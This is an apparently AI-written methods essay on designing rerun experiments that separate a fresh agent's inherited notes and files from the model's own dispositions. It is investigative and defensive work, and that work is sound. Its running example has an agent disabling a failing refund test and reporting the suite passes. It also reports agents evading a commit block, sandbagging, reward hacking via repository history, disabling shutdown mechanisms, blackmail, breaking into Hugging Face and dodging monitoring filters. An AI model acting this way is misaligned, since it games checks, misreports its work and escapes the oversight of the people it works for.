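# Separating inherited workspace state from model dispositions as causes of a fresh agent's behavior

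## What a fresh agent inherits, and why the cause of its behavior matters

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. Agents often work on one project over many separate runs, and a new run usually starts without the earlier conversation. Yet it sometimes continues something an earlier run was trying to do. The agent may have read about it in a file, or the same model, in the same situation, may have arrived at the same idea again. The behavior looks the same either way, so telling the two causes apart requires an experiment that starts new runs with the files removed, rewritten or swapped and checks what changes.

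Suppose a coding agent is working on a shop's payment code, and a test that checks whether refunds round to the right cent keeps failing. The agent disables the test, finishes its task and writes in its notes, "Keep the refund test disabled." The next day, a developer starts a new run and asks for a fully passing test suite before a release. The new agent leaves the refund test disabled and reports that the suite passes. It probably did so because of the note, but an agent could easily do the same without one, since a disabled test cannot make the suite fail.

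### What a reset clears and what it leaves

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three layers where an agent's abilities can reside: weights, context and harness. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model, and they stay the same from one run to the next unless the developer changes the model. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time: instructions, conversation and tool output. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), provides the tools, loads any memory and sets the limits of the run.

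A reset clears only the context window. A fresh instance is a new run that starts after a reset, with no conversation history. For a long time, designers could treat that as a clean slate. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) says the safety argument for an agent that forgets everything covers only one episode, and holds that the agent is safe if the current prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. The argument fails once a later run can read what an earlier run left behind.

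Workspace state is everything outside the model's weights that remains after a run and that a later run can read. It includes notes, instruction files, repositories, caches and shared services. Ding and colleagues also include lists of open commitments, stored permissions and login credentials. They note that an old summary can override fresh evidence just because the memory system retrieves it more readily. Filtering the current prompt does not fix this, because the fault is in the stored record, which the next run will load again.

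Yesterday's agent and today's therefore share the weights, the workspace, and the task with its harness. If a behavior recurs after a reset, the cause is one or more of these, or chance. The part that comes from the weights is a disposition, meaning a trained tendency to behave in a certain way. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, uses the related word "propensity" for "what models will try to do". This is narrower than everything a model can do, and it is the right sense for the refund test because any coding agent can disable a test, so we need to know whether this one tends to.

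An aim also needs a definition that an investigator can check. Here it means an objective that a run's actions pursue, which the investigator identifies by markers chosen before the test. In the example, the marker could be that the refund test is still disabled at the end of a run whose task was to get the full suite passing. The marker means little without that task, because an agent asked only to change the color of the checkout button would also leave the test disabled, without pursuing any aim by doing so.

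### Files that load automatically and files that the agent must open

A file in the workspace affects a run only if its text gets into the context window. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes two ways this can happen. The harness finds certain rule files before the run starts and inserts them in full. Ordinary files enter only when the agent decides to read them. Some material falls in between. A rule file in a subfolder loads when the agent accesses a file in that folder. For "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, the agent sees a name and a description and has to fetch the rest.

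Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes what a fresh instance receives. At launch the harness inserts CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions. It also inserts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of MEMORY.md, an index of the notes that the agent writes for itself. Longer notes sit in separate topic files, which the agent opens on demand. So every fresh instance receives a sentence about the refund test at launch if it is on line 30 of MEMORY.md, but none does if it is on line 230. If the sentence is in a topic file, only the instances that open that file see it.

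Suppose two models get the same folder, and only one keeps the test disabled. If the note loads automatically, both models received it and responded to it differently. If the note is in a topic file, one model may never have opened it.

Loading a file automatically does not guarantee that the agent will follow it either. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", and the harness delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. If yesterday's agent added its sentence about the refund test to CLAUDE.md, today's agent receives it in the same position as a human's instructions and may be unable to tell who wrote it.

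Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent's obedience to a rule depends on how the rule is delivered. They wrote nine small tasks, each of which required the agent to follow one rule, delivered the rules in eight ways, and ran every combination four times. When they moved the same rules from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, a file name that many other coding agents use, Claude Code did not load the file, and obedience to three of the nine rules fell from all four runs to none. According to Anthropic, Claude Code from version 2.1.277 on reads AGENTS.md by default when the project has no CLAUDE.md, so the same model in the same folder could now behave differently because of a software update.

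The comparison also shows that a behavior matching a rule in a file can't automatically be credited to the file. One rule forbade a certain system call. All four runs obeyed it under every form of delivery, and all four also obeyed it when the agent never saw the file. No run under any condition obeyed another rule, about which of two instructions should take priority. Four runs per cell is very few, but these results are probably enough to show that an agent can fail to follow a rule in its files and can behave as a rule requires without having seen it.

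### Five candidate causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework for investigating agent incidents, separates system factors, such as training and design, from contextual ones. An email that brings hidden instructions into an office assistant's context would be a contextual factor. This division is a little too coarse for inherited behavior, because a file and a disposition can act together, and because a file can influence an agent without containing instructions. It is useful to distinguish five candidate causes.

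The simplest thing a fresh agent can inherit is a stated aim. The note contains an instruction, and the agent reads it and complies. When Zhang and colleagues tested an indentation rule under Aider, another coding harness, all four runs followed it with the file loaded, and none did without it.

An inferred aim is one the agent works out from a file that holds only facts. If the note had read "The refund test fails on the build server. Any failing test blocks the release," it would contain no order, yet an agent with a release to prepare might well conclude that the test should stay off. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on finding out why models misbehave, describes a similar case with the model DeepSeek R1. The model's environment included documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well, and the model often took this as an instruction to score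 badly. An investigator who searched such a folder for commands would find none and might wrongly rule out the files as the cause.

An unaided aim does not depend on an inherited file. The same post reports a coding task in which pre-existing type errors blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from committing its work. In 13% of runs, the model got around the block and left the errors unfixed, against the wording of its prompt. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which fits the explanation that it was avoiding work. In the refund case, a model with this tendency would leave the test off whether or not a previous agent had written about it.

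The task or the harness can also invite the behavior from almost any model. If the developer asks only for a passing suite, and the harness doesn't count a disabled test as a failure, leaving the test disabled is the easiest way to finish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, which looked like self-preservation. According to the post, the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behavior disappeared once the instructions made the priority clear. Hopman and colleagues studied a prompt line that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 86% to 18%, so the line explains most of the behavior, but the remaining 18% must have another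 cause.

An aim that a model forms unaided is easy to confuse with one that its situation invites, since both lead to re-derivation, in which a fresh instance arrives at the earlier aim without access to the files that carried it. Re-derivation is not unusual; Zhou and colleagues note that agents often work out long procedures afresh when they could have followed a stored version. But it does not show whether the cause lies in the model or in the situation. To find out, an investigator has to put other models in the same situation. Kimi's 13% comes from one model, and the blocked commit was a fairly strong invitation.

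Lastly, a file may trigger a tendency that only some models have. Suppose the note said "Lost three hours to the refund test yesterday." Most models read this and start debugging, but one model, which training has made prone to shortcuts, takes it as a reason to leave the test alone. Removing the note or using a different model would each prevent the behavior. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of such an interaction when they ran two models under the same harness, as both scored identically on all nine rules. But those were mostly mundane coding rules, where one would least expect models to differ.

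### Different causes need different repairs

The team that owns the payment code can edit the files, change the task or harness, or retrain or replace the model. Which of these repairs works depends on what caused the agent's behavior.

| Cause | What the note contains in the example | Repair that reaches the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Keep the refund test disabled." | Delete or correct the note |
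| Inferred aim | "The refund test fails on the build server. Any failing test blocks the release." | Fix the test or the release rule; if only the note goes, the next agent can discover the same facts |
| Unaided aim | Nothing about the test | Retrain or replace the model |
| Invitation | Nothing about the test | Ask for working refunds, and have the harness count a disabled test as a failure |
| Triggered tendency | "Lost three hours to the refund test yesterday." | Retrain or replace the model; deleting the note removes one trigger among many possible ones |

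A wrong diagnosis does harm either way. If the team deletes the note but the model would have turned the test off without it, the test will be off again by the next release, with no note to explain why. If the team retrains a model that was only following the file, it spends a lot of money, perhaps makes the model worse at following files, and leaves the file in place for the next model.

An unwanted action can sometimes be blocked without diagnosing its cause. In Claude Code, a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, can reject any change that disables a test, whatever the model decides. That is probably enough for a confused or obedient agent, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why it may not be enough in general. A simple filter on destructive commands will stop a model that deletes monitoring code because it mistakenly thinks this will speed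 things up, whereas a model that intends to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter. The post therefore lists, among the things an investigation should establish, whether a behavior is "a robust disposition or a fragile artifact of the specific setting".

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

What causes an agent's behavior is now a practical question. On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which agents act against human intent. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during an internal test. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges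 independent root-cause investigations*.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it. Investigators should establish which models took part and under what conditions, what safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should then look for the root cause, such as training runs that reinforced the behavior, and check whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address it. METR asks that investigators have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches through the training data, and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

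The most thorough investigation would include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. METR has in mind ablations of training data, which require retraining the model. Removing a note from a folder takes almost no effort by comparison, so it makes sense to try that first. Both experiments require a model that the investigator can run.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* reports that METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face case, one of those whose agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI also restricted the investigation to the week of the attack. METR has since begun to examine incidents at Anthropic, but Tom's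 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such access remains voluntary, and the companies still largely control what outsiders can see.

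## Turning the question into comparisons between reruns

An investigator with the access that METR lacked can start as many fresh instances as the budget allows, each on its own copy of the same folder. The payment team can then measure how often the refund test ends up disabled with yesterday's note and how often without it. The team has to compare these rates because it cannot repeat the same run without the note, and so cannot find out directly whether the note caused today's disabled test.

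Y(m, w) is the probability that a fresh instance of model m, started on workspace w, shows the aim, which here means leaving the refund test off. If 14 of 20 instances leave it off, the estimate of Y is 70%.

The task, the harness and the length of the run also affect this rate, so the team has to hold them constant in every arm (condition) of the experiment. One line in the prompt explained most of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail, and a longer run gives an agent more time to find the failing test and disable it. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) kept the harness the same and changed only the model when they handed one model's history to another.

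### Four quantities and the questions they answer

Suppose model A left the notes, and the team is considering replacing it with model B. Let w₁ be the folder as A left it, and w₀ the same folder without the notes. Running each model in each folder gives four arms. The numbers in the table are invented, and "points" means percentage points.

| | With A's notes (w₁) | Without them (w₀) | Removal effect |
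|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Model B | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Model effect | 30 points | 18 points | Interaction: 12 points |

The removal effect, Y(m, w₁) − Y(m, w₀), is how much the rate would fall if the team cleaned the notes out of the folder and kept its model. For A, it is 50 points.

The re-derivation rate is Y(m, w₀), and it tells the team what will be left after the cleanup. A large removal effect is no guarantee that this will be small. Deleting the notes helps A a great deal, and one run in five still leaves the refund test off. (How many of the original runs would have done so anyway is a separate matter, on which reruns can only set bounds.)

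The model effect, Y(A, w) − Y(B, w), helps the team decide whether to replace the model. Its value depends on the folder. Replacing A with B gains 30 points if the notes stay, but only 18 if the team has already deleted them.

The interaction is the difference between the two removal effects, 50 − 38 = 12, which equals the difference between the two model effects, 30 − 18 = 12. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for trials of two treatments at once: the rate with both treatments, minus the rate with each treatment alone, plus the rate with neither. Here that is 70 − 20 − 40 + 2 = 12.

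The interaction shows whether the effect of one repair depends on the other. Deleting the notes alone removes 50 of the 70 points, and replacing the model alone removes 30. Doing both removes 68 points rather than 80, because adding the two effects counts 12 points twice.

A triggered tendency would show up as a large interaction. In a pure case, A might disable the test in 70% of runs with the notes and 2% without them, while B stayed at 2% in both folders. The removal effect would be 68 percentage points for A and zero for B.

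In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them toward environmental investments. On their own, the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. In another condition, the models took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash continued the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal.

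Without the inherited history, these models would have looked the same, but an investigator who tested only Qwen would probably have blamed the history alone. The experiment is better evidence that such interactions exist than of how large they usually are, because the inherited material was a transcript in the context window rather than a file, and every model took over from the same GPT-4o-mini run.

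### The size of an interaction depends on the scale

The invented notes raise A's rate by 50 percentage points and B's by 38, but they multiply A's rate by 3.5 and B's by 20. Their effect is therefore larger for A when measured as a difference and much larger for B when measured as a ratio. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale in this way.

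According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of these two scales. The statement "we found an interaction" is therefore weak unless it is reported with the scale.

For choosing a repair, I expect percentage points to be the right scale in nearly all cases, because they translate directly into runs. In 1,000 runs, deleting the notes prevents about 500 disabled tests under A and 380 under B, even though B's rate falls by a larger factor. Ratios make more sense for studying a mechanism that works in stages. For example, if the note is in a topic file, the agent has to open the file and then act on the note, and the two probabilities multiply.

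If the notes make one model more likely to disable the test and another less likely, the interaction remains under any change of scale. The two effects go in opposite directions whether we measure them as ratios or as differences in percentage points.

### Why there is no single share due to the model

Readers of the team's report will probably want one number for how much of the problem came from the model. The lowest figure in the table is 2%, for B without the notes, and the highest is 70%, for A with them, which leaves a difference of 68 points to explain.

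With B in the clean folder, the rate is 2%. If the investigator changes the model first, the rate rises to 20%, and adding the notes then raises it to 70%, so the model accounts for 18 points and the notes for 50. If the investigator adds the notes first, the rate rises to 40%, and changing the model then raises it to 70%, so the model accounts for 30 points and the notes for 38.

So the model's share is 26% or 44%, depending on the order. More runs would not settle it, as they would only measure the same four rates more precisely. The 12 points in dispute appear only when A and the notes come together, and whichever the investigator changes last gets the credit for them. (A team making repairs starts from the other end, at 70%, so for them the model accounts for 30 points if they change it first.)

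A common solution is to average over the possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which dates from 1953 and comes from the theory of how cooperating players should divide their winnings. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) calls it "the canonical answer" to what a participant contributes to a joint outcome, and mentions a system that uses it to decide which memories an agent should keep. Two factors have only two possible orders, so the model's share is (18 + 30) / 2 = 24 points and the notes' share is (50 + 38) / 2 = 44, which splits the interaction equally between them.

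The method's shares always add up to the total and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order. Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up. But these are conditions for dividing winnings fairly among people who each have a claim, and nothing about how the agent works makes an equal split of those 12 points correct. Replacing the model would gain the team 30 points with the notes in place and 18 without, so 24 would be the average gain only if exactly half of the team's folders contained the notes.

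*MemTrial* (2026), a paper on memory in agents that manage investments, names the Banzhaf value as the other classic way to divide a joint payoff. It averages a factor's contribution over every combination of the other factors, while the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the factors can be added. The two give the same result with two factors, but can differ with three. Suppose the aim appears in 60% of runs when model A, the notes and a lax harness are all present, and never otherwise. The Shapley value gives each factor 20 percentage points, while the Banzhaf value gives each 15 and leaves 15 unassigned.

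A model's share also changes with its surroundings. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports Shapley values for models of different sizes that bid for tasks as a group. After the group was given a memory, the largest model's value fell in every type of task and at every level of difficulty, while the smaller models' values generally rose. The drop doesn't seem to reflect a change in the largest model's own ability.

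*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tool use, planning and memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, memory's Shapley value, a weighted average of its effect across combinations, was −0.016 on a set of factual questions and +0.015 on a set of math problems. On the math problems, adding memory to an agent with tool use and reflection raised accuracy from 33% to 38%, but if the agent also had a reasoning component, adding memory lowered accuracy from 43% to 42%. With only 100 problems, these differences may well be due to chance. A developer deciding whether to give a particular agent memory would still do better to compare that agent's results with and without memory than to rely on the average.

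The model's share also depends on which model is used for comparison. The team can take notes out of a folder, but it can't run the folder without a model, so any share "due to the model" is due to using A instead of B.

### Lewontin's argument about genes and environment

Geneticists had much the same dispute over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), Lewontin responded to people who used heritability estimates, above all for IQ, to argue about how far changing the environment could alter a trait. He first separated two problems. Sometimes we want to know which of two alternative causes produced a case, such as whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from an ordinary mixture of genes and circumstances. At other times, several causes have acted together and we want to know how much each contributed.

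That second question may have no answer. Lewontin wrote that if two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

Both problems come up with the refund test. If an instance disabled the test without ever loading the note about three lost hours, the investigator can rule out the note as a cause of that run's behavior. But if a model prone to shortcuts took the note as an excuse to disable the test, the note and the disposition produced the behavior together, and the investigator can't say how much each contributed.

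Researchers who cannot divide a single case into separate causes often use the analysis of variance to divide up the variation in a population instead. It splits the differences between individuals into parts associated with their genes, their environments and the interaction between the two, with the remainder attributed to chance. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with another one. The result is "local" because it depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

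The invented table shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a company uses A for half its runs and B for the other half, and half the folders for each model contain the notes. In an analysis of variance that leaves out chance differences between runs, the model would account for 23% of the variation, the notes for 76% and the interaction for 1%. Now suppose the notes spread to 95% of the folders for each model. The models, the notes and all four rates are unchanged, but the model would now account for 70% of the variation and the notes for 30%.

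A manager who read "70% due to the model" would presumably replace A, which would lower the company's overall rate from 53% to 38%. Deleting the notes everywhere would lower it to 11%. The notes account for little of the variation only because almost every folder has them.

Ronald Fisher, who developed the analysis of variance, warned in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" (quoted in Bourrat 2022). *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) argues that the technique is badly suited even to its usual purpose of measuring which factor is responsible for more of the variation in a population.

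Lewontin thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Y(m, w) is the same kind of table, with models in place of genotypes and workspaces in place of environments. He thought an analysis of variance reveals how the causes work only when their effects are additive, meaning that a change of environment makes the same difference to every genotype. It then no longer matters which combinations are common. In the refund example, the notes would have to add the same number of points to every model's rate. Lewontin warned against assuming additivity just because the interaction looks small in the data, since the data may cover only a narrow range of environments. The 1% in the company's first analysis is an example, since it comes from the same 12 points that made the team's two repairs overlap.

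For complex human traits, nobody can fill in such a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* imagines cloning a tall student and a short one and swapping the environments in which the clones grow up, but notes that we can do this only with plants and other experimental organisms. We can make the same kind of swap with language models, because every fresh instance of a model runs on the same weights, a folder is easy to copy, and the investigator can put any model in any folder. So if the models are still available to run, there is rarely a good reason to infer causes from the variation in old logs.

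*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far real models are from additive. The researchers had each of nine models write the last turn of conversations that each of the nine had begun, and measured how the score changed compared with a model finishing its own conversation. They then predicted each change by adding two numbers, one for the model that wrote the earlier turns and one for the model that finished. These predictions accounted for 70% of the variance on a reading test and 74% on an instruction-following test. The remaining variance was either specific to the pair of models or noise.

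That is quite a good fit, but the estimates did not carry over well from one test to the other. How much a finishing model gained or lost from other models' conversations had a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two tests, while the influence of the model that wrote the earlier turns had a correlation of about 0.6. With nine models these correlations are rough, and the study measured scores, not aims. Even so, I would be reluctant to assume that a model that ignores inherited notes in one kind of task will ignore them in another.

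### Local comparisons can still guide a repair

The natural reply to Lewontin is that people make decisions in particular situations, so a local measurement can be what they need. The payment team wants to know what will happen if it deletes these notes from this folder and keeps model A, and the removal effect of 50 points measures exactly that. It doesn't matter to the team that another company would get a different number. Drug trials are also local, since they measure an effect in the patients who took part, and doctors reasonably use them.

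A local result can even be more useful than a general one. Suppose the sentence about losing three hours raises the rate of disabled tests by 40 percentage points in projects with a release deadline, and lowers it by 40 points in projects without one, where agents take it as a reason to fix the test properly. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the average effect is zero. A developer who relied on that average would leave the note in every project, although those with a deadline would be much better off without it.

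*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* makes a similar point formally. When causes interact or tend to occur together, the analysis of variance misestimates heritability, but an explicit causal model can still give the effect of a particular intervention. I don't think Lewontin would have objected. He wanted an analysis of causes because it would tell people how to intervene, and he criticized people who used a result from one population to predict the effects of changes they had never tested.

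The 50-point result applies only to one task, one harness and one run length. An update that changes which files load at launch could make it obsolete, and the team would then have to run the arms again.

A company deciding whether to retrain a model has a harder problem, since the model will work in thousands of folders, many of which don't exist yet. The company has to test a sample of workspaces and decide how much weight to give each. *Diversity and its causes*, in discussing Lewontin's argument, raises the equivalent question about genes and environments, which is whether the analysis should treat them all as equally common, use the frequencies that history has produced, or use whatever distribution suits the researcher's interests. If folders with and without the notes count equally, replacing A with B gains 24 points, but if they are weighted by use, and 95% of runs start in a folder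 with the notes, it gains a little over 29. The company should therefore publish the rate for each workspace along with any average, so that a team with a different mix of folders can calculate its own average.

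## Preparing the reruns: snapshots, hidden channels and sample size

The payment team can trust its table of four rates only if the runs in the clean folder could not read yesterday's notes and the arms differed only in the notes and the model. Both conditions are easy to break, because agents leave copies of their notes in places where developers seldom look, and an experimenter who deletes files usually changes something else too.

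### Listing every channel

The team first lists everything that yesterday's run could write and today's run can read, starting with the project folder. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds agents as ordinary operating-system processes and sorts their state by how long it lasts. Process memory disappears when the program exits, while files stay. In between are environment variables, which are short settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. A Quine agent can save its progress in an environment variable and restart with an empty context, so wiping the project folder would not erase that progress.

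The inventory by Ding and colleagues also covers things outside the machine, including triggers, such as a rule that starts an agent under certain conditions, and commitments the agent has already made elsewhere, such as a half-finished purchase. They also point out that the contents of a deleted record can survive in material derived from it.

| Channel | How the refund note could get through | Precaution |
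|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | The harness keeps its own version in the user's home directory | Include the home directory in the snapshot |
| Version history | An earlier commit still contains the deleted note | Rebuild the repository as a single commit in every arm |
| Environment variables | The shell passes on a summary of yesterday's progress | Start every run with the same fixed list of variables |
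| Package and build caches | A cached build still has the test switched off | Clear or restore the cache before every run |
| Summaries and search indexes | A search returns text from the deleted note | Rebuild them after removing the note |
| Shared services | A run in another arm leaves a message or a package | Give each run a private copy, or block the service |
| Background processes | A server from yesterday still holds the old setting | Restart it, or restore its memory too |

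Built-in memory is easy to miss because it is stored outside the project. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a set of third-party notes, Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default, and all worktrees of a repository on one machine share it. A developer might well create a worktree (an extra working copy of the repository) for each arm. The "clean" arm would then load yesterday's note at launch, and every run could add to what the next one reads.

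OpenAI's *Memories* describes two settings in Codex, the company's coding agent. One controls whether new sessions can be used to create memories, and the other controls whether Codex inserts existing memories into later sessions. If an investigator turns off only the second, the runs can still add to the memories. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a feature that builds memories from what is on the screen, so a developer who opens the old notes to check them could conceivably pass them to a later agent.

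If memory was on when the behavior first appeared, the team should normally leave it on in every arm and treat the saved memories as part of the workspace. Switching it off would change the harness as well as the notes.

Version history needs particular care with coding agents. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of a benchmark built from bugs that real projects had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of 731 runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Cursor then replaced the history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

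If model A searches old commits and model B does not, a note left in the history raises only A's rate in the "clean" folder, and the team will mistake a leak for a disposition. An approved package registry can also be a leak if runs can write to it or to a cache in front of it. In the OpenAI case of 2026, a shared package service became a channel between agents.

### Freezing and restoring the workspace

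Once the list is complete, the team saves everything on it in a snapshot, which must be restored before every run. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how developers already do this when they train agents, saving one prepared environment and restoring it for each run. Without the restore, the first instance might write "Refund test disabled again" in the notes, and by the twentieth run the agent would be responding to what nineteen earlier instances had left behind.

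A copy of the files may not be enough if yesterday's agent left something running, such as a test server. *DeltaBox* warns that restoring the files without the processes leaves the two inconsistent. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that the usual way to copy a Docker container, by stopping, saving and restarting it, discards whatever was in memory. That loss does no harm if the machine would have restarted overnight anyway, but if the server would still have been running for the next agent, the snapshot has to include it.

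Remote services are harder to restore than local files. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the changes in the database. The paper's system, also called Planarian, therefore records how to undo each supported remote change, for instance by keeping the original values of the database rows. A simpler option for the payment team could be to give each run its own copy of the database. If the team can neither copy a service nor undo changes to it, they should block that service in every arm and report that the experiment did not cover it.

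Tools built for other purposes can also undo the reset. After Planarian restores an earlier state, it gives the harness a description of that state and the outcomes of earlier attempts, which the harness can add to the agent's context. This helps an agent looking for a better way to do its task. In this experiment, it would give a fresh instance the history it should lack, so the team would have to turn this feature off.

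### Logging what each run reads

Zhang and colleagues complain that current memory systems keep no record of what they put into the context. Recording a file's path isn't enough, because the content at that path can change and some rule files pull in others. The team should save the full text of every request the harness sends to the model, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) of every file a run opens.

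Runs in the same arm may read different material. Zhang and colleagues compared three systems that search for stored memories, and even the best delivered only 79% of the shared material to every related task on the first attempt. Researchers can use the log to count how many instances opened the note, which might be only 12 of 20 in the intact arm.

All 20 runs still count, including those in which the agent didn't open the old notes. An agent that opens them may be more thorough in general, or may have got stuck, and either could affect what it does with the refund test. Using only the 12 runs in which the agent read the notes would compare a selected group with an unselected clean arm. The removal effect compares all the runs in one arm with all the runs in the other, and the log helps explain it afterwards.

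### Holding everything else constant

The prompt, tools and maximum run length are easy to hold constant. The model is harder, because a provider can update it without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The team should use a dated version if the provider offers one, and run all the arms in the same period.

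The amount of reasoning before an answer also belongs on the list of settings to hold constant across arms. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions about gaining resources and influence for itself. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. If this setting differed between arms, an investigator could easily attribute its effect to the notes.

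Memory and processing limits can also affect an agent's results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same Claude model on the same tasks under different limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and infrastructure errors ended 0.5% of attempts rather than 5.8%. In the refund example, a run that crashes before it reaches the failing test will count as one that left the test alone. The team should report crashes for each arm and decide in advance whether to replace those runs.

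Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this, and Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results could differ by about 3 points between servers. So the team should mix runs from the different arms in random order on the same machines, rather than running all the intact folders in the morning and the clean ones at night.

None of this will make two runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating each setup ten times on 500 tasks. Success rates for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repetitions. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. The team therefore has to compare rates rather than single runs.

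### Writing down the markers and scoring blind

In the refund example, the marker is a test still disabled at the end of the run. This doesn't settle whether to count an agent that deletes the test, or one that changes the expected refund so that the wrong amount passes. The team should decide before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be hard to ignore which choice makes the notes look like the cause.

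Markers chosen because they differed sharply in early runs tend to show smaller differences in new ones. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior, and self-interest was one of the two with the clearest shifts, at about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest, the shift was 12 points. A team that reads its first 20 transcripts, picks the behavior that differs most between the arms and then counts those 20 runs as evidence will tend to overestimate the difference in the same way. It can use the first runs to find markers, but it needs new runs to test them.

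A script should score the runs wherever possible, so that the same rule applies to every arm. Here, it can check the state of the refund test. Choi and colleagues had a language model look through transcripts for promising features, but then measured each feature by a fixed rule, such as the average number of words in a product search.

Some markers require judgment, such as whether the agent's final report was misleading. The person or model judging them should not know which arm a run came from. Cursor's auditor was similarly not told whether a run had passed, though it saw the task and the whole transcript. Hiding the arm is harder, because a transcript in which the agent quotes "Keep the refund test disabled" reveals it. The team can cut file contents and quotations from the transcript, or show the judge only the final report and code changes. It can also test whether the scoring is blind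 by asking the judge to guess the arm, since guesses much better than chance would show that it isn't.

Two judges should score a sample of the same runs, but their raw agreement can mislead when the aim is rare. In an example from Jarmak (2026), *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two graders score 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but they would agree on 82% if they failed items at random at the same rates. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44. If failing an item meant judging that a run had the aim, the graders would agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that either flagged.

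### A sham arm and a planted token

When the team removes the notes, it also copies a folder, runs a script on it and perhaps changes file dates or permissions, and an agent might respond to any of these. A sham arm, like sham surgery in medicine, tests for this by having the same script take the notes out and put them back unchanged. If agents in the sham arm behave differently from those in the untouched arm by more than chance, something in the handling affects them.

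Chance alone produces sizable gaps. To check the method, Kaplan sampled each of 40 setups twice without changing anything. The two samples, of 180 questions each, typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and in 2 of the 40 cases the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, as expected by chance. With 43 runs per arm and a rate near 65%, even if the sham and untouched arms had exactly the same rate, the data couldn't rule out a handling effect of up to about 17 points in either direction (the 90% interval). Narrowing that to 5 points would take nearly 500 runs per arm.

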